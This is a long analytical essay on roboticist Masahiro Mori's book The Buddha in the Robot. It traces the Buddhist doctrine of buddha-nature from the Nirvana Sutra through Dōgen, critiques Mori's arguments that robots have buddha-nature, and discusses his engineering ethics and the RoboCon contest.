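# Masahiro Mori's The Buddha in the Robot and the claim that robots have buddha-nature

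## Mori, his book and the Buddhist teaching behind it

In a 1974 book known in English as *The Buddha in the Robot*, the Japanese robot engineer Masahiro Mori claimed that robots have buddha-nature. Mahāyāna Buddhism, the main form of Buddhism in East Asia, connects this quality with becoming a buddha. Mori meant that everything that exists has buddha-nature, including rocks, rivers and bacteria, and he saw no reason to exclude machines. He did not mean that robots think or feel, or that they someday will.

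### An engineer turns to Buddhism

Mori (12 February 1927 – 12 January 2025) worked on robots for nearly forty years. He became a professor of control engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology (now the Institute of Science Tokyo) in 1969 and retired in 1987, according to the university's *Obituary* (2025). Outside Japan, he is best known for "The Uncanny Valley", a two-page essay from 1970. In it he proposed that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until a nearly perfect likeness suddenly repels them, as a corpse or a cold artificial hand does. He advised designers to stop before that point.

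Hardly anyone responded to the essay at the time. In *An Uncanny Mind*, an interview with Kageki (2012), Mori recalled that universities thought of robots as toys and that he felt everyone was against him. In the year the essay was published, he founded a think tank, the Jizai Kenkyūjo or Mukta Institute, to advise companies and research centres on automation. (*Jizai* in Japanese and *mukta* in Sanskrit both mean something like "free".) In *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"*, Borody (2013) thinks that the institute matters more to Mori's reputation in Japan than the essay does.

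Sources differ on when Mori became interested in Buddhism. Takeshi Kimura, in *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism*, traces the interest to Mori's student days, when he took to heart the criticism that engineers have no philosophy. Frederik Schodt (2020), in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, reports Mori saying he became intensely interested only around the time of the institute. Both accounts can be true, since Mori could have remembered the criticism for twenty years before doing much about it.

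Mori took up Zen, especially the Rinzai school, and practiced it thoroughly. Rinzai trains its students with koans, which are questions or stories that nobody can settle by reasoning alone. He chanted the Heart Sutra, a very short scripture on emptiness, while gargling in the morning and when he lost his temper while driving. If the telephone rang while he was practicing at home, his young daughter told the caller to try again later.

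Robotics also gave Mori a reason to look at Buddhism. Schodt explains that Mori could not study the parts of the human body without asking how each part belongs to the whole body, and the body to the universe around it, and that Buddhism addressed these questions. In the opening of his 1974 book, which Kimura quotes, Mori writes that he had wondered since childhood why a dog has the shape it has, and that the puzzle dissolved in an instant when he started designing robots. He could now declare, he wrote, that dogs have buddha-nature too, and robots had led him to see the Buddha. He was probably thinking as an engineer, since someone who has had to make a leg carry a body can see why each part of a dog is where it is. But that insight alone does not lead to the claim that dogs have buddha-nature, which also depends on Buddhist teaching.

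### The book

Kōsei in Tokyo published the Japanese original in 1974 as *森政弘の仏教入門* (*Mori Masahiro no bukkyō nyūmon*, "Masahiro Mori's Introduction to Buddhism"). Its subtitle translates roughly as "the search for human truth as seen from robot engineering". The book had reached its ninth printing by 1979. Kōsei issued a new edition in 2003, for which Mori wrote that robots of course have buddha-nature.

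Charles S. Terry's English translation draws on a second book as well as that one. A library entry for Mori's *The Buddha in the robot* (1980) lists two Japanese originals, the introduction to Buddhism and a work romanised as *Shingen*, for which it gives neither Japanese characters nor a date. Any chapter of the English book may therefore come from either, so the whole text can't safely be dated to 1974. Sources also differ on when the English book was published. The same entry gives 1980 and "3rd ed.", while Borody gives 1981, the year in general use. The entry is probably a cataloguing error, since a third edition would not have appeared a year before the first.

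### The basic terms

A buddha is someone who has fully awakened and is free of delusion and craving; buddhahood is that state. Buddhism teaches that people suffer because they cling to things, and that they cling because they take things, above all themselves, to be more solid than they are. The teaching of non-self is meant to correct this mistake. It holds that nobody will find a permanent, separate self in a person or in anything else. In an old Buddhist dialogue that illustrates this, the monk Nāgasena asks a king whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels, the frame, or something over and above them. The chariot is none of these, although the king did arrive in it.

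The chariot does have causes and relations. Someone built it, its parts hold one another in place, and people use it to travel. Buddhists teach that each thing exists only through its causes and its relations to other things, which they call dependent arising. Mahāyāna thinkers concluded that nothing exists independently with a fixed essence of its own, and they called this emptiness. Terry's translation uses "the Void", which can mislead, because emptiness in this sense is a fact about things, not a great nothing that lies behind them.

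Mahāyāna Buddhism also has its own ideal figure, the bodhisattva, who seeks awakening for the sake of all others and helps them towards it. This raises the question of whether everyone can reach awakening, and the idea of buddha-nature (Japanese *busshō*) began as a way of saying that they can.

From early on, the claim that beings have buddha-nature had two meanings. Buddha-nature can be the potential to become a buddha, or it can be the awakened reality that beings already are but fail to notice. One of the first scriptures on the subject, the *Tathāgatagarbha Sūtra*, has nine similes for buddha-nature, and they support both meanings. In one, a shoot sprouts from a small fruit and still has to grow. In another, gold has fallen into filth but is still gold and only needs washing. Much of the later argument is between people who see buddha-nature as a potential and people who see it as already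 complete.

Both images concern sentient beings, such as people and animals, which can feel and suffer. Insentient things, such as stones and tiles, do not suffer and so have nothing to escape from, which makes it unclear why anyone would attribute buddha-nature to them.

### From living beings to tiles

The Mahāyāna *Nirvana Sutra* made the doctrine famous in East Asia. The sentence that all living beings have buddha-nature occurs thirteen times in its Chinese version. But in one passage the Buddha sets buddha-nature apart from insentient things, naming walls, tiles and stones.

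According to Mori, the Buddha said that "all things" have buddha-nature, and "all things" clearly includes rocks, trees and rivers as well as living things. That wording is not in the sutra. Some eight hundred years of Chinese and Japanese argument separate the sutra's sentence from Mori's version, but he skips this history and treats its conclusion as the starting point.

The Chinese monk Jizang (549–623) reasoned that if beings and their surroundings are not ultimately separate, and beings have buddha-nature, then grasses and trees must have it too. But he added that plants have no minds, so in the ordinary sense they do not become deluded or wake up.

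Zhanran (711–782), a master of the Tiantai school, went further in a short polemical dialogue, the *Diamond Scalpel*. He identified buddha-nature with suchness, the way things really are. Suchness is everywhere, he argued, so denying buddha-nature to a tile would mean that the way things really are stops where the tile begins, which makes no sense. He took the passage about walls, tiles and stones to be a provisional teaching for hearers who were not ready for more.

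The argument is valid if a reader accepts that buddha-nature is suchness, and it depends entirely on that premise. Someone who thinks of buddha-nature as a capacity to awaken will answer that a tile has no such capacity, whatever is true of suchness. Zhanran did not need to suppose that tiles meditate, because on the Tiantai view a being and its world are not two things. When a person awakens, that person's whole world, including its tiles, takes part.

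In Japan, monks went on to ask whether a tree could become a buddha in its own right. A text traditionally attributed to Ryōgen (912–985), a monk of Tendai, the Japanese branch of Tiantai, describes a plant's life as a complete religious path. Sprouting corresponds to a person's first resolve to seek awakening, growth to practice, and so on through fruit and decay. The saying that grasses, trees and the land itself all become buddhas came from Tendai circles.

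*Does AI Have Buddha-Nature?*, a paper on a robot that a Kyoto temple enshrined as a bodhisattva, quotes formulas for two different claims, "insentient beings are buddha-nature" and "insentient beings become buddhas". A person can hold that a stone is buddha-nature without expecting it to become a buddha. Mori needs only the first claim for his argument about robots.

Moro Shigeki (師茂樹, 2020) argues in *AI·佛性·倫理* that explaining the doctrine of plants becoming buddhas as native Japanese culture, and joining it to pantheism, produced an invented tradition. He is arguing against writers about Japanese robots, who often trace these ideas to an ancient Japanese feeling for nature. The doctrine's history in China supports him, because the decisive arguments there came from commentators interpreting a scripture.

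### Dōgen's "Busshō"

The version that reached Mori comes from Dōgen (1200–1253), who founded the Sōtō school of Zen in Japan. In the autumn of 1241 he wrote "Busshō", a chapter of his collection, the *Shōbōgenzō* or "Treasury of the True Dharma Eye". He opens with the sentence from the *Nirvana Sutra* and reads it in a way its grammar does not allow.

The Chinese phrase is pronounced *shitsu u busshō* in Japanese. *Shitsu* is an adverb meaning "without exception" and *u* is the verb "have", so the phrase means that living beings without exception have buddha-nature. But *u* also means "exist", and philosophers used it as a noun, "being". Dōgen combines *shitsu* and *u* into a new noun, "the entirety of beings", so that the phrase means the entirety of beings *is* buddha-nature. Living beings are one part of that entirety. In this reading nothing *has* buddha-nature, because there is no longer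 a distinction between an owner and its property.

Dōgen then rejects the usual alternative views of buddha-nature in *Buddha Nature* (2023), the Sōtō school's official translation. Some people think of buddha-nature as a self that pervades the world. Dōgen attributes this view to Śreṇika, a non-Buddhist who debates with the Buddha in the *Nirvana Sutra*, and criticizes Buddhists who hold it. Others mistake buddha-nature for perceiving and knowing. Still others picture it as a seed that sprouts when the rain of the teaching waters it. Dōgen replies that even in that picture, the root, trunk, branches and leaves are buddha-nature just as they are, as well as the seed.

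Dōgen also rejects the seed picture's implication that buddha-nature appears only later. According to a Zen saying, buddha-nature appears "if the time arrives", which people had taken as advice to practise and wait. Dōgen reads "if it arrives" as "it has arrived", meaning that the time has always already arrived and buddha-nature is always appearing. He says that those who wait for it are staring vacantly at the Milky Way.

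At the end of the chapter he answers plainly that buddha-nature is fences, walls, tiles and pebbles. The *Nirvana Sutra* had excluded almost the same things.

"Busshō" also discusses the most famous koan on the subject. A monk asked the Chinese master Zhaozhou (778–897) whether a dog has buddha-nature, and Zhaozhou answered *wu*, in Japanese *mu* ("no" or "there is none"). This seems wrong, since a dog is a sentient being and the sutra excludes none. Wumen Huikai, who put the story first in his thirteenth-century collection *The Gateless Barrier*, told students to concentrate on the word day and night, and not to take it as either nothingness or the opposite of "yes". In a longer version, Zhaozhou tells another monk that the dog does have buddha-nature. Dōgen comments on both answers and sides with neither. He reads *mu* (non-being) and *u* (being) as two ways of naming what the dog is.

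A Zen student who says he can now declare that dogs have buddha-nature almost certainly has this story in mind. A Rinzai teacher would not accept a flat "yes" offered as doctrine. But Mori presented his claim as something he had come to see while designing machines, not as doctrine, and that is closer to how a koan works.

### Dōgen at third hand

In his chapter on buddha-nature, Mori says a young man asked him where in us it is located, whether in the head, the heart or somewhere else. Mori had no answer and went to look for one. He remembered that Dōgen's *Shōbōgenzō* had a section on the matter. Instead of working from Dōgen's text, he gives the gist of the section, which he says he translated freely from a lecture by Yuian Iwasawa.

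The name may be a mistake for Kishizawa Ian (1865–1955), the best-known lecturer on the *Shōbōgenzō* in the first half of the twentieth century, whose career Terebess Online's *Kishizawa (Minpō) Ian* recounts. The characters of his personal name, 惟安, can also be read "Yuian", and the first character of his surname, 岸, looks much like 岩, which can be read "Iwa". The date also fits, since a volume of his lectures, 岸沢 and 門脇 (1972), in *正法眼蔵全講 第2巻*, came out two years before Mori's book. This is only a guess from the look of the characters, but if it is right, Mori had an excellent source.

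Mori's paraphrase is faithful in places. He writes that buddha-nature is not an organ like the liver, that it has no shape of its own, that it is in every single hair, and that it belongs to both things that feel and things that do not. "Everything that exists is made of buddhanature" is close to Dōgen's sentence about the entirety of beings, although "made of" turns buddha-nature into a kind of material.

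Elsewhere Mori loses what is distinctive about Dōgen's view. He writes that hands and feet "contain" buddha-nature, and that it "inhabits" things and fills the universe. This wording makes buddha-nature something that things have, which is the idea Dōgen's pun was meant to remove. Dōgen also rejects the picture of something that fills the world, warning that "nothing is hidden anywhere" does not necessarily mean that being fills every realm. Mori also writes that religious practice aims to recover buddha-nature "in its original state", but for Dōgen nobody has lost it, and he expressly denies that it is an "original being".

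The largest change comes just after the paraphrase, where Mori calls buddha-nature "the principle or law that moves everything". In the introduction to the official translation, buddha-nature is almost the opposite, "not an abstract principle of being, but the actual occurrence of things". An engineer might understandably prefer a law, because laws govern machines and a law that moves everything also moves robots. It is harder to know what to do with "fences, walls, tiles, and pebbles". But the idea of buddha-nature as a law is Mori's own, or his lecturer's, and cannot be attributed to Dōgen.

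### Two Buddhists against buddha-nature

Some Buddhists think the whole tradition went wrong long before Mori. In the 1980s Hakamaya Noriaki and Matsumoto Shirō, both scholars at Komazawa University, which the Sōtō school founded, began to argue that buddha-nature thought is not Buddhism, a position known as Critical Buddhism. As Swanson's English-language survey in *Zen Is Not Buddhism* (1993) shows, they were rejecting an almost universal assumption of Japanese Buddhism, that all beings, including plants and rocks, are inherently enlightened.

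Matsumoto starts from the Sanskrit term for "buddha-nature", *buddhadhātu*. He says *dhātu* means a place to put something, a foundation. On his reading, the doctrine therefore holds that a single, real ground underlies the many things of the world, which arise from it and are less real than it is. He argues that this is just what the Buddha denied. If each thing exists only through causes and relations, it has no underlying ground. And if a person has no permanent self, there is no reason to give the universe one. The *Nirvana Sutra* gives Matsumoto some support, since it calls buddha-nature permanent and even calls it the true self.

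Hakamaya also raised a moral objection. If everything is already enlightened as it is, then injustices are too, and nobody has grounds for changing them. He was thinking of his own school, which at the time had to answer for its part in discrimination against Japan's outcast communities. The doctrine that master and outcast share one buddha-nature sounds egalitarian, but it can help keep both in their existing social positions.

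Defenders usually reply that the critics mistake a way of encouraging people for a theory of what the world rests on. The same objection comes up in the *Laṅkāvatāra Sūtra*, another Mahāyāna scripture, where the Buddha is asked how this teaching differs from the self of the non-Buddhists. He answers that he uses such language for people who are frightened by non-self, and that he means emptiness by it. Sallie King defends the doctrine in a similar way in her essay "The Doctrine of Buddha-Nature Is Impeccably Buddhist" (1997), arguing that it tells people they can awaken and should practise, and that it does not posit a substance.

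That reply works better for Dōgen than for the *Nirvana Sutra*, which is hard to interpret without a true self. Dōgen attacks the idea of an all-pervading self as fiercely as Matsumoto does, and his buddha-nature consists of tiles and pebbles, so nothing underlies it. Hakamaya himself found support in the writings of Dōgen's last years, but not in "Busshō".

Mori is more open to Matsumoto's criticism than Dōgen is. He can cite Dōgen in support when he says that everything is buddha-nature. But he also says that buddha-nature moves and creates everything, which makes it the kind of single source of many things that Matsumoto was describing.

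## The argument, step by step

Mori argues for the claim in one chapter, "The Buddha-nature in the Robot". The magazine *Tricycle* printed an adapted version as *Does a Robot Have Buddhanature?* (Mori, 2023). The argument reads more like a talk than a proof. He starts with a young man's question, then discusses a flood, a globe, a car and a thermostat before he reaches robots.

### The part nobody installed

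The young man asked where buddha-nature is located because he had read that people should cultivate their own buddha-nature and respect it in others. He could not tell which part of himself to cultivate or which part of another person to respect. Mori thinks the usual answer, the mind and the emotions, is too narrow, because all things have buddha-nature and so machines must have it too. But he builds robots and does not remember ever putting a buddha-nature into one.

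Following his paraphrase of Dōgen, Mori concludes that buddha-nature is the law that moves everything, not a part. An engineer's complete parts list therefore can't show that a robot lacks buddha-nature. Gravity isn't on the list either, but it still acts on the robot. Mori's own comparison is with the monkey in *Journey to the West*, who travels to the end of the world and discovers that he has never left the Buddha's hand.

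He then argues that people fail to see buddha-nature everywhere because they look for it only in what suits them. They see it in a playful dachshund but not in a dog that snaps. Dung and carrion disgust people but feed flies and vultures, and plants need the carbon dioxide that people breathe out as waste. His main example is Lake Okutama, Tokyo's chief source of water, which had run dangerously low in recent summers. When a typhoon filled it, everyone was relieved, until the lake overflowed and the current swept away houses downstream. For Mori, the water has the same buddha-nature whether it keeps people alive or kills them.

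The flood example removes one bad reason for denying that something has buddha-nature, but it does not give a reason for thinking that water has it. It also does not affect the objection that robots lack buddha-nature because they have no minds, since that objection is not based on convenience.

### Land and sea, driver and car

Mori next argues that things get their identity from one another. On a globe, the ocean surrounds the land and the land surrounds the ocean, though people think of lakes as surrounded by land and of the ocean as something else. Land and sea are each what they are because of the other. Mori makes a similar point about the earth and the sun. Each appears to circle the other, depending on which one an observer treats as fixed. He says the main point of Copernicus and Galileo was only that both are bodies floating in space.

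That is poor history, since both men argued that the earth goes round the sun. It also leaves out the difference in mass. An observer may describe the motion from either body, but astronomers say that the earth does the orbiting because the sun is about 330,000 times as massive. Two things can depend on each other unequally, and the same difficulty comes up when Mori applies the idea to machines.

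While driving to work one day, Mori wondered why he was so sure that he was driving the car and not the other way around. To make the car turn right, he had to move his hands in the particular way its design required. A machine does what people want only if they do what it requires. He argues that more automation does not change this. A door might open when someone steps on a mat, says "open sesame" or just thinks "open", but even in the last case the person has to think the right thought. Mori says the machine then exercises control over people's minds.

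By this point in the argument, "control" has a weak meaning. A door that opens in response to a thought limits which thoughts will open it, much as a lock limits which keys will, but it does not make anyone want to go through.

### The thermostat, with numbers

Mori offers an example without people for readers who don't accept that machines control people. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Mori jokes that if the thermostat had a brain, it would think it controlled the room's climate, and if the room could talk, it would claim to control the thermostat. In fact, the thermostat, the heating and the air work as one unit.

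Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, so the thermostat switches the heater on. The heater alone would warm the room by 3 °C an hour, but each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 8 °C outside, the loss at 18 °C is 1 °C an hour, so the room warms by about 2 °C an hour and reaches 20 °C in a little over an hour. The thermostat then switches the heater off, the room cools, and the cycle starts again. The thermostat and the temperature each determine what the other does next, so the relation is so far as symmetrical as Mori says.

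Now suppose the temperature outside falls to 5 °C. To hold the room at 20 °C, the heater has to run half the time, up from 40%. The room has changed how the thermostat behaves, but its temperature is still 20 °C. If someone turns the dial to 22 °C, the room warms to 22 °C, and the air temperature can't change the dial setting. The room and the thermostat affect each other, but a person outside the loop chose the target of 20 °C.

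As a control engineer, Mori certainly knew this, and the next step in his chapter amounts to an answer. He imagines a reader objecting that people have wills and machines do not, and that it insults human dignity to suggest machines are not subordinate. In reply, he asks what a human will is.

Mori says he can build a robot that looks for a socket and recharges itself when its batteries run low. The robot seems to go to the socket of its own free will, but he gave it the appetite. He says his own relation to the Buddha is the same as the robot's relation to him, because the Buddha, or emptiness, created him, and every blink of his eyelids results from the Buddha's will. The person who chose 20 °C is therefore not outside the system either. She chose it because she shivers at 15 °C and sweats at 28 °C, and she did not choose to have a body like that.

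Mori soon concludes that since emptiness makes people and people make machines, emptiness makes machines too. In his view, what controls and what is controlled are both manifestations of buddha-nature, and when someone operates a machine, "the buddha-nature is operating the buddha-nature".

Three arguments are mixed together in the chapter, and they are easier to judge separately.

### From everything to robots

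1. Everything that exists has buddha-nature.
2. Robots exist.
3. Therefore robots have buddha-nature.

The logic is sound and nobody disputes that robots exist, so the conclusion depends entirely on the first premise. Mori takes that premise from Buddhist tradition without arguing for it. The argument would work just as well for a paper clip or a robot with burnt-out motors, so success or failure in robotics has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true.

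It is also unclear what the premise means. If buddha-nature is the law that moves everything, then saying a robot has it just means that the robot moves according to that law, and most people with no interest in Buddhism would agree. Mori needs a reason to call the law buddha-nature and not just physics. The closest he comes is saying that everything in the world has a meaning, which he illustrates with the flies and the carbon dioxide. Those examples show that everything is useful to something, which is a weaker claim.

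### From the maker to the thing made

1. Emptiness brings human beings into being.
2. Human beings make robots.
3. If emptiness brings a maker into being, it also brings into being whatever that maker makes.
4. Therefore emptiness brings robots into being.
5. Whatever emptiness brings into being has buddha-nature.
6. Therefore robots have buddha-nature.

The third premise is false if "brings into being" means making in the ordinary sense. A baker's parents made the baker, but they did not bake the bread. The premise is much more plausible if the phrase means only that a thing depends on causes and relations, since without the parents there would have been no baker and no loaf. Mori can keep the premise on this reading, and Buddhists normally explain emptiness as this kind of dependence.

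But on that reading Mori does not need the human maker. A robot depends directly on ore, electricity, mathematics and funding, so it is as empty as anything else, and it would be just as empty if no human had made it. The maker matters to the argument only if emptiness makes things, as an engineer does, and Mori often writes as if it does. Jundo, the priest who founded the Zen community Treeleaf, quoted the passage about the Buddha's will in a forum discussion and wrote that it "does sound a bit deistic". He wondered whether Mori just meant the laws of nature. Kokuu (2023), in *[FutureBuddha] Do Robots have Buddha Nature?*, a fellow priest, answered that Mori meant that human creativity also arises dependently, so an invention comes from everywhere and not from one person alone.

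Kokuu's reading is more charitable, and a later remark by Mori supports it. In a 2009 interview, which Paré and Grimaud (2012) published in French, Mori called the Buddha "the truth of the universe" and said that statues of the Buddha are only provisional instruments. A truth has no plans or wishes, so "the Buddha's will" would have to be a figure of speech.

His later books suggest the opposite. According to Kimura, Mori came to explain emptiness through *saṃskāra*, a Sanskrit term he used for a formative force that pervades the universe, makes things, follows laws and exerts control. He compared this force to the electricity behind appliances, which come in endless varieties but rely on a few basic electrical effects, such as heating, magnetism and discharge. If the universe contained nothing but electricity, then electricity would be the formative force. Mori also kept the orthodox point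 that each thing exists through its conditions and vanishes if even one of them changes. But electricity is a real thing underlying the appliances, and the teaching of emptiness was supposed to deny that anything of the kind underlies things. A force like this gives the argument from the maker some support, but accepting it means giving up the doctrine the argument started from.

The fifth premise is that what emptiness makes must have buddha-nature. Nothing in the chapter shows this, unless emptiness and buddha-nature are two names for the same thing. If they are, the premise just repeats that everything has buddha-nature, and the argument depends on the same assumption as the argument from everything to robots.

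### From the robot's appetite to the human will

1. A robot that recharges itself seems to act of its own free will.
2. In fact its designer gave it the appetite it acts on.
3. Human beings also act on a will that they did not give themselves.
4. Therefore having a will does not set human beings apart from machines.

This is the most original argument in the chapter and the only one that depends on a robot. Mori looks at a robot's hunger, knows exactly where it came from, and asks whether his own is any different, rather than trying to raise the robot to the level of a person. According to *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, he held that to learn the Buddhist way is to perceive oneself as a robot.

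The third premise is hard to deny. Nobody chooses to get hungry, and people who train themselves to want different things do so because of some earlier wish. But the comparison with a designer implies more. Mori decided that his robot should seek out sockets, and he could have decided otherwise. If the Buddha is the truth of the universe, nobody decided that people should get hungry. Without a designer, the analogy shows that the human will has causes, which is enough to refute anyone who thinks the will is uncaused, but it doesn't show that everything with causes works in the same way.

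In Paré and Grimaud's 2009 interview, Mori himself pointed to a difference between people and robots. When the conversation turned to whether robots should be more polite than people, he laughed and said that this was simply a matter of programming. A robot cannot go against its program, he said, unlike a human being who has been taught rules. He could still insist that a rude person never steps outside the Buddha's laws, because breaking a rule of etiquette does not break a law of nature. But that person has still gone against what a teacher taught, which the robot he had in mind could not do with its program. A hungry person may also decide to fast. So the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a will does not place people outside the network of causes. It may still set them apart from a self-charging robot within that network.

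### Potential buddhas or finished ones

Even if all three arguments worked, it would be unclear what Mori had proved, because the English book contains two different claims, based on the two old meanings of "buddha-nature". The claim on page 13, in a sentence Borody quotes, is that robots have buddha-nature in the sense of "the potential for attaining buddhahood". The claim on page 174, in the paraphrase of Dōgen, is that everything that exists is made of buddha-nature.

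The page 174 claim could be true of a robot that does nothing. The page 13 claim requires that the robot could one day become a buddha, and nothing in the chapter supports that. Mori's examples of the flood, globe, car and thermostat show at most that robots belong to the same web of causes as everything else. A tile belongs to it too, and Mori doesn't explain how either could become a buddha. The explanation of buddha-nature as a potential may be there only to help English readers with an unfamiliar term, but if so, it doesn't fit the argument that follows.

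Mori's later statements also fit page 174 better. According to Kimura, Mori wrote in a 2014 book that giving robots self-awareness would be needless meddling, since there is no self to be aware of. Mori also wrote that robots are awakened just as they are and, unlike people, are not lost. Kimura admits to being puzzled that Mori could equate Buddhist awakening with a machine that has never practised.

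An anecdote that Moro quotes from Mori's 2018 book with Hiroko Kamide helps to explain it. An old monk who met Mori at a station in Nagano thought that robots were the enemies of humanity, but changed his mind when Mori told him that robots have no deluded passions. When Mori told this story to his meditation teacher, Gotō Eizan, Gotō was surprised that the monk had not already known this about robots. He said that robots are awakened from the start and show their buddha-nature completely, and that only human beings are deluded, so only they have a path to practise.

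On this view, a robot has no potential for buddhahood, because it has nothing left to attain. Moro points out that Mori does not grant that insentient things can resolve to seek awakening or can practise. Mori differs here from the Japanese Tendai thinkers who believed that plants do both.

The later claim also has a weakness. A buddha is both free of delusion and fully awake. A robot of the kind Mori built is free of delusion about itself only because it has no beliefs about itself, and it is not awake. To count this as awakening, Mori has to return to the view that all things are already buddha-nature. On that view, the robot's freedom from passion is irrelevant, because deluded people are buddha-nature too.

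### Agents who are not agents

Linda Pope and Ted Metzler objected in 2008 that Mori treats people both as agents and as no agents at all. The chapter does both. Mori drives to work, designs robots and gives them appetites. Yet he also says that every movement of his hands results from the Buddha's will, and that when a driver seems to be operating a car, buddha-nature is operating buddha-nature. Borody makes a similar complaint. He writes that people are both one with everything and separate from it, and he considers Mori's blurring of the two a serious flaw because individual identity has dignity.

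The standard Buddhist reply is that both descriptions are true, each at its own level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory of Two Truths in India*, the philosopher Nāgārjuna attributed this distinction between conventional and ultimate truth to the Buddha. It is conventionally true that Nāgasena's king arrived in a chariot, though ultimately there is no chariot beyond its parts. Neither statement refutes the other, and the conventional one is the one to use for practical purposes such as travel.

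Siderits (2008) applies the distinction to free will in a view he calls paleo-compatibilism. On this view, people are free in the way that moral responsibility requires, and the physical and mental elements that make up a person are causally determined. Both claims are true, but in ways that can't be compared, and they seem to conflict only when someone mixes talk of persons with talk of parts. *Buddhist Reductionism and Free Will* (2012), a critical review of his arguments, compares the two levels to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the world as people ordinarily picture it and the world as science describes it.

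This would answer Pope and Metzler if Mori kept the levels apart, but he mixes them constantly. In his summing-up, the Buddha makes a human being and gives him a will, which he then imposes on a machine that the Buddha also created. This puts persons, wills and the ultimate source of everything into a single chain of command. His examples have the same problem. The car that makes its driver turn the wheel and the room that switches the thermostat are ordinary causes, and an engineer can describe their effects completely without mentioning emptiness. They can illustrate the ultimate description, but if the levels are separate, they cannot be evidence for it.

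Siderits's view also fits awkwardly with Mori's because it comes from early Buddhist reductionism, whose ultimate description of reality is about small parts, while Mori's is about one whole that acts through everything.

Some philosophers reject the two-level solution. In *Freedom from responsibility*, Coseru argues that it compromises the traditional notion of moral responsibility and leaves ethical conduct indistinguishable from merely pragmatic acts. If talk of persons is only a useful convention, then blaming a reckless driver may be only a way to make roads safer. Some Buddhists could accept that, but it is harder for Mori. He ends the chapter by calling accidents and pollution a warning to people who have forgotten the buddha-nature in their machines, and a warning is useful only to people who can act on it.

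## What Mori asked of engineers, and his place in Japanese robot ethics

At the end of his chapter, Mori writes that people perfect their own buddha-nature by respecting the buddha-nature in other people and in things, including machines. He calls this the most crucial rule of living and says he learned it from robots, because they are simpler than people. People resent someone who behaves terribly and doubt that there is any buddha in him, but when a machine causes trouble, they can more easily see that they themselves have gone wrong. Mori wanted people to understand accidents and pollution in this way.

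This is a good working habit for an engineer. An investigator who asks why the guard was off, instead of blaming the press for crushing a hand, may prevent the next injury. But calling the failure "ours" obscures who failed. At Minamata, in southern Japan, a chemical company discharged mercury into the sea and poisoned people who ate the local fish. The warning came to fishing families, who had not run the plant. Mori also treats typhoons and floods as warnings, and it is even harder to say whose failure they indicate.

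Mori showed his own respect for things in everyday ways. In The Japan Times' *The best ideas are born in bed, in the toilet* (2011), he thanks his chopsticks and hears a squeaking hinge as a request for oil. He advises people to use a flashlight a little every day, because he says it is sad not to be used, and to hold a small funeral before parting with an object. This respect does not rule out taking a machine apart. In the 2009 interview, Mori told Paré and Grimaud about the priest of a poor temple who chopped up a statue of the Buddha and burned it to warm a freezing traveller. Paré suggested that one could dismantle a robot too, if necessary, and Mori laughed and agreed.

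### Power, greed and stepping back

In a passage of the 1974 book that Kimura quotes, Mori also writes that people now share their lives with powerful machines, and that multiplying human power by machine power produces a force they must be mature enough to control. He considers it the job of religion, by which he means Buddhism, to bring them to that maturity. "Multiplying" is the right word because a machine can increase a careless person's effectiveness by the same factor as a careful person's.

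Mori returned to the subject in a 2019 television interview. According to Marui (2022), in *The Idea of Fusing Duality into Unity*, he held that any technology may serve good or bad, so its users have to control their minds. His example was a car, which needs both an accelerator and a brake. He thought that good and bad likewise share a ground that is neither good nor bad, and that someone with enough mental control can turn the bad into good by returning it to that ground. This may help someone who has already decided what to use a technology for, but it is less help to an engineer deciding whether to refuse to design a weapon.

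Mori worried most about greed. Kimura reports that Mori thought science and technology had become too closely tied to it, and that his remedy was *taiho*, or "stepping back". He wanted engineers to withdraw into their own minds, reconsider what they want, and then come back and invent a different kind of technology. One of his examples is a boat that uses the river's current, rather than an engine, to move forward. He also told The Japan Times that most of the functions on televisions and mobile phones are unnecessary.

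The idea already appears in "The Uncanny Valley". Mori opens that essay with relations in which more of one thing always brings more of another, as when a driver presses the accelerator and the car speeds up. In a passage Borody quotes, Mori writes that people come to think everything works this way, and so they keep pushing "without understanding the effectiveness of pulling back". For a Buddhist, craving is an obvious exception. Borody describes it as a desire for a permanent self, which nobody can fulfil, so giving people more goods will not end it.

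Kimura doubts that Buddhism can play the role Mori gave it, because most Japanese people now encounter it only at funerals. Meditation also does not remove pressure from employers, since an engineer who steps back from greed may still have to meet a manager's deadline for a new model.

### The robot contest

Mori taught this outlook mainly by getting people to build things. In 1982 he founded RoboCon, a robot contest that has spread around the world, though some sources date it to 1981 or 1988. He had the idea in the bath on 29 August 1981, as he told The Japan Times, and held the first contest on 5 February 1982. Tokyo Tech's *"Roots of Robocon" monument unveiled* (2019) also gives 1982, when the contest was part of a course in control engineering. The Institute of Science Tokyo gives 1988 because the broadcaster NHK began televising a version for technical colleges that year.

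The first students had to build a machine that would carry a person as fast as possible on the energy of two D-size batteries. (Mori remembered one battery, but the university's monument has two.) One of the four groups covered 60 metres in 22.6 seconds, about the speed of a jogger. Another struggled for seven minutes and eight seconds while everyone laughed, and Mori said this failure later led to many discoveries. NHK kept the task almost unchanged. Miyasaka (1999), in *Practical Examples of Manufacturing Education through the NHK Robot Contest*, recalls that his college received a letter in June 1988 announcing a race to carry a 60-kilogram person 50 metres on two batteries.

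The monument bears Mori's motto, *monotsukuri wa hitotsukuri*, roughly "making things is making people". He believed that students become so absorbed in a robot that they forget themselves and are aware only of the robot. He thought the same happens to a photographer who "becomes" the scene in the viewfinder. Kimura reports that Mori saw the logic of the *Diamond Sutra* in this absorption. The sutra, a Mahāyāna scripture on emptiness, repeatedly uses the pattern "A is not A, therefore it is A". For instance, it says that specks of dust are not specks of dust, and that this is why they are called specks of dust. The denial rejects the idea that dust has a fixed essence, but people can still use the word as a convenient name.

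In the contest, the pattern presumably begins with a student who thinks of herself as a maker, separate from the robot. She loses that sense of separateness and so becomes a maker in a fuller sense. Mori claimed that students go through this without having heard of the sutra.

Many people will recognise the absorption he describes, but it falls short of the sutra in one respect. If only the robot is left, the student has let go of herself but not of the robot, and under the sutra's teaching neither would have a fixed essence. Absorption also has no moral direction, since a person can lose herself just as completely in making a bomb. Mori told Paré and Grimaud about a practice that does give it direction, in which a carver of buddha statues meditates before starting and bows and prays before every stroke of the chisel. RoboCon has nothing so strict, though Mori said its message was to love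 others and share the joy of making things.

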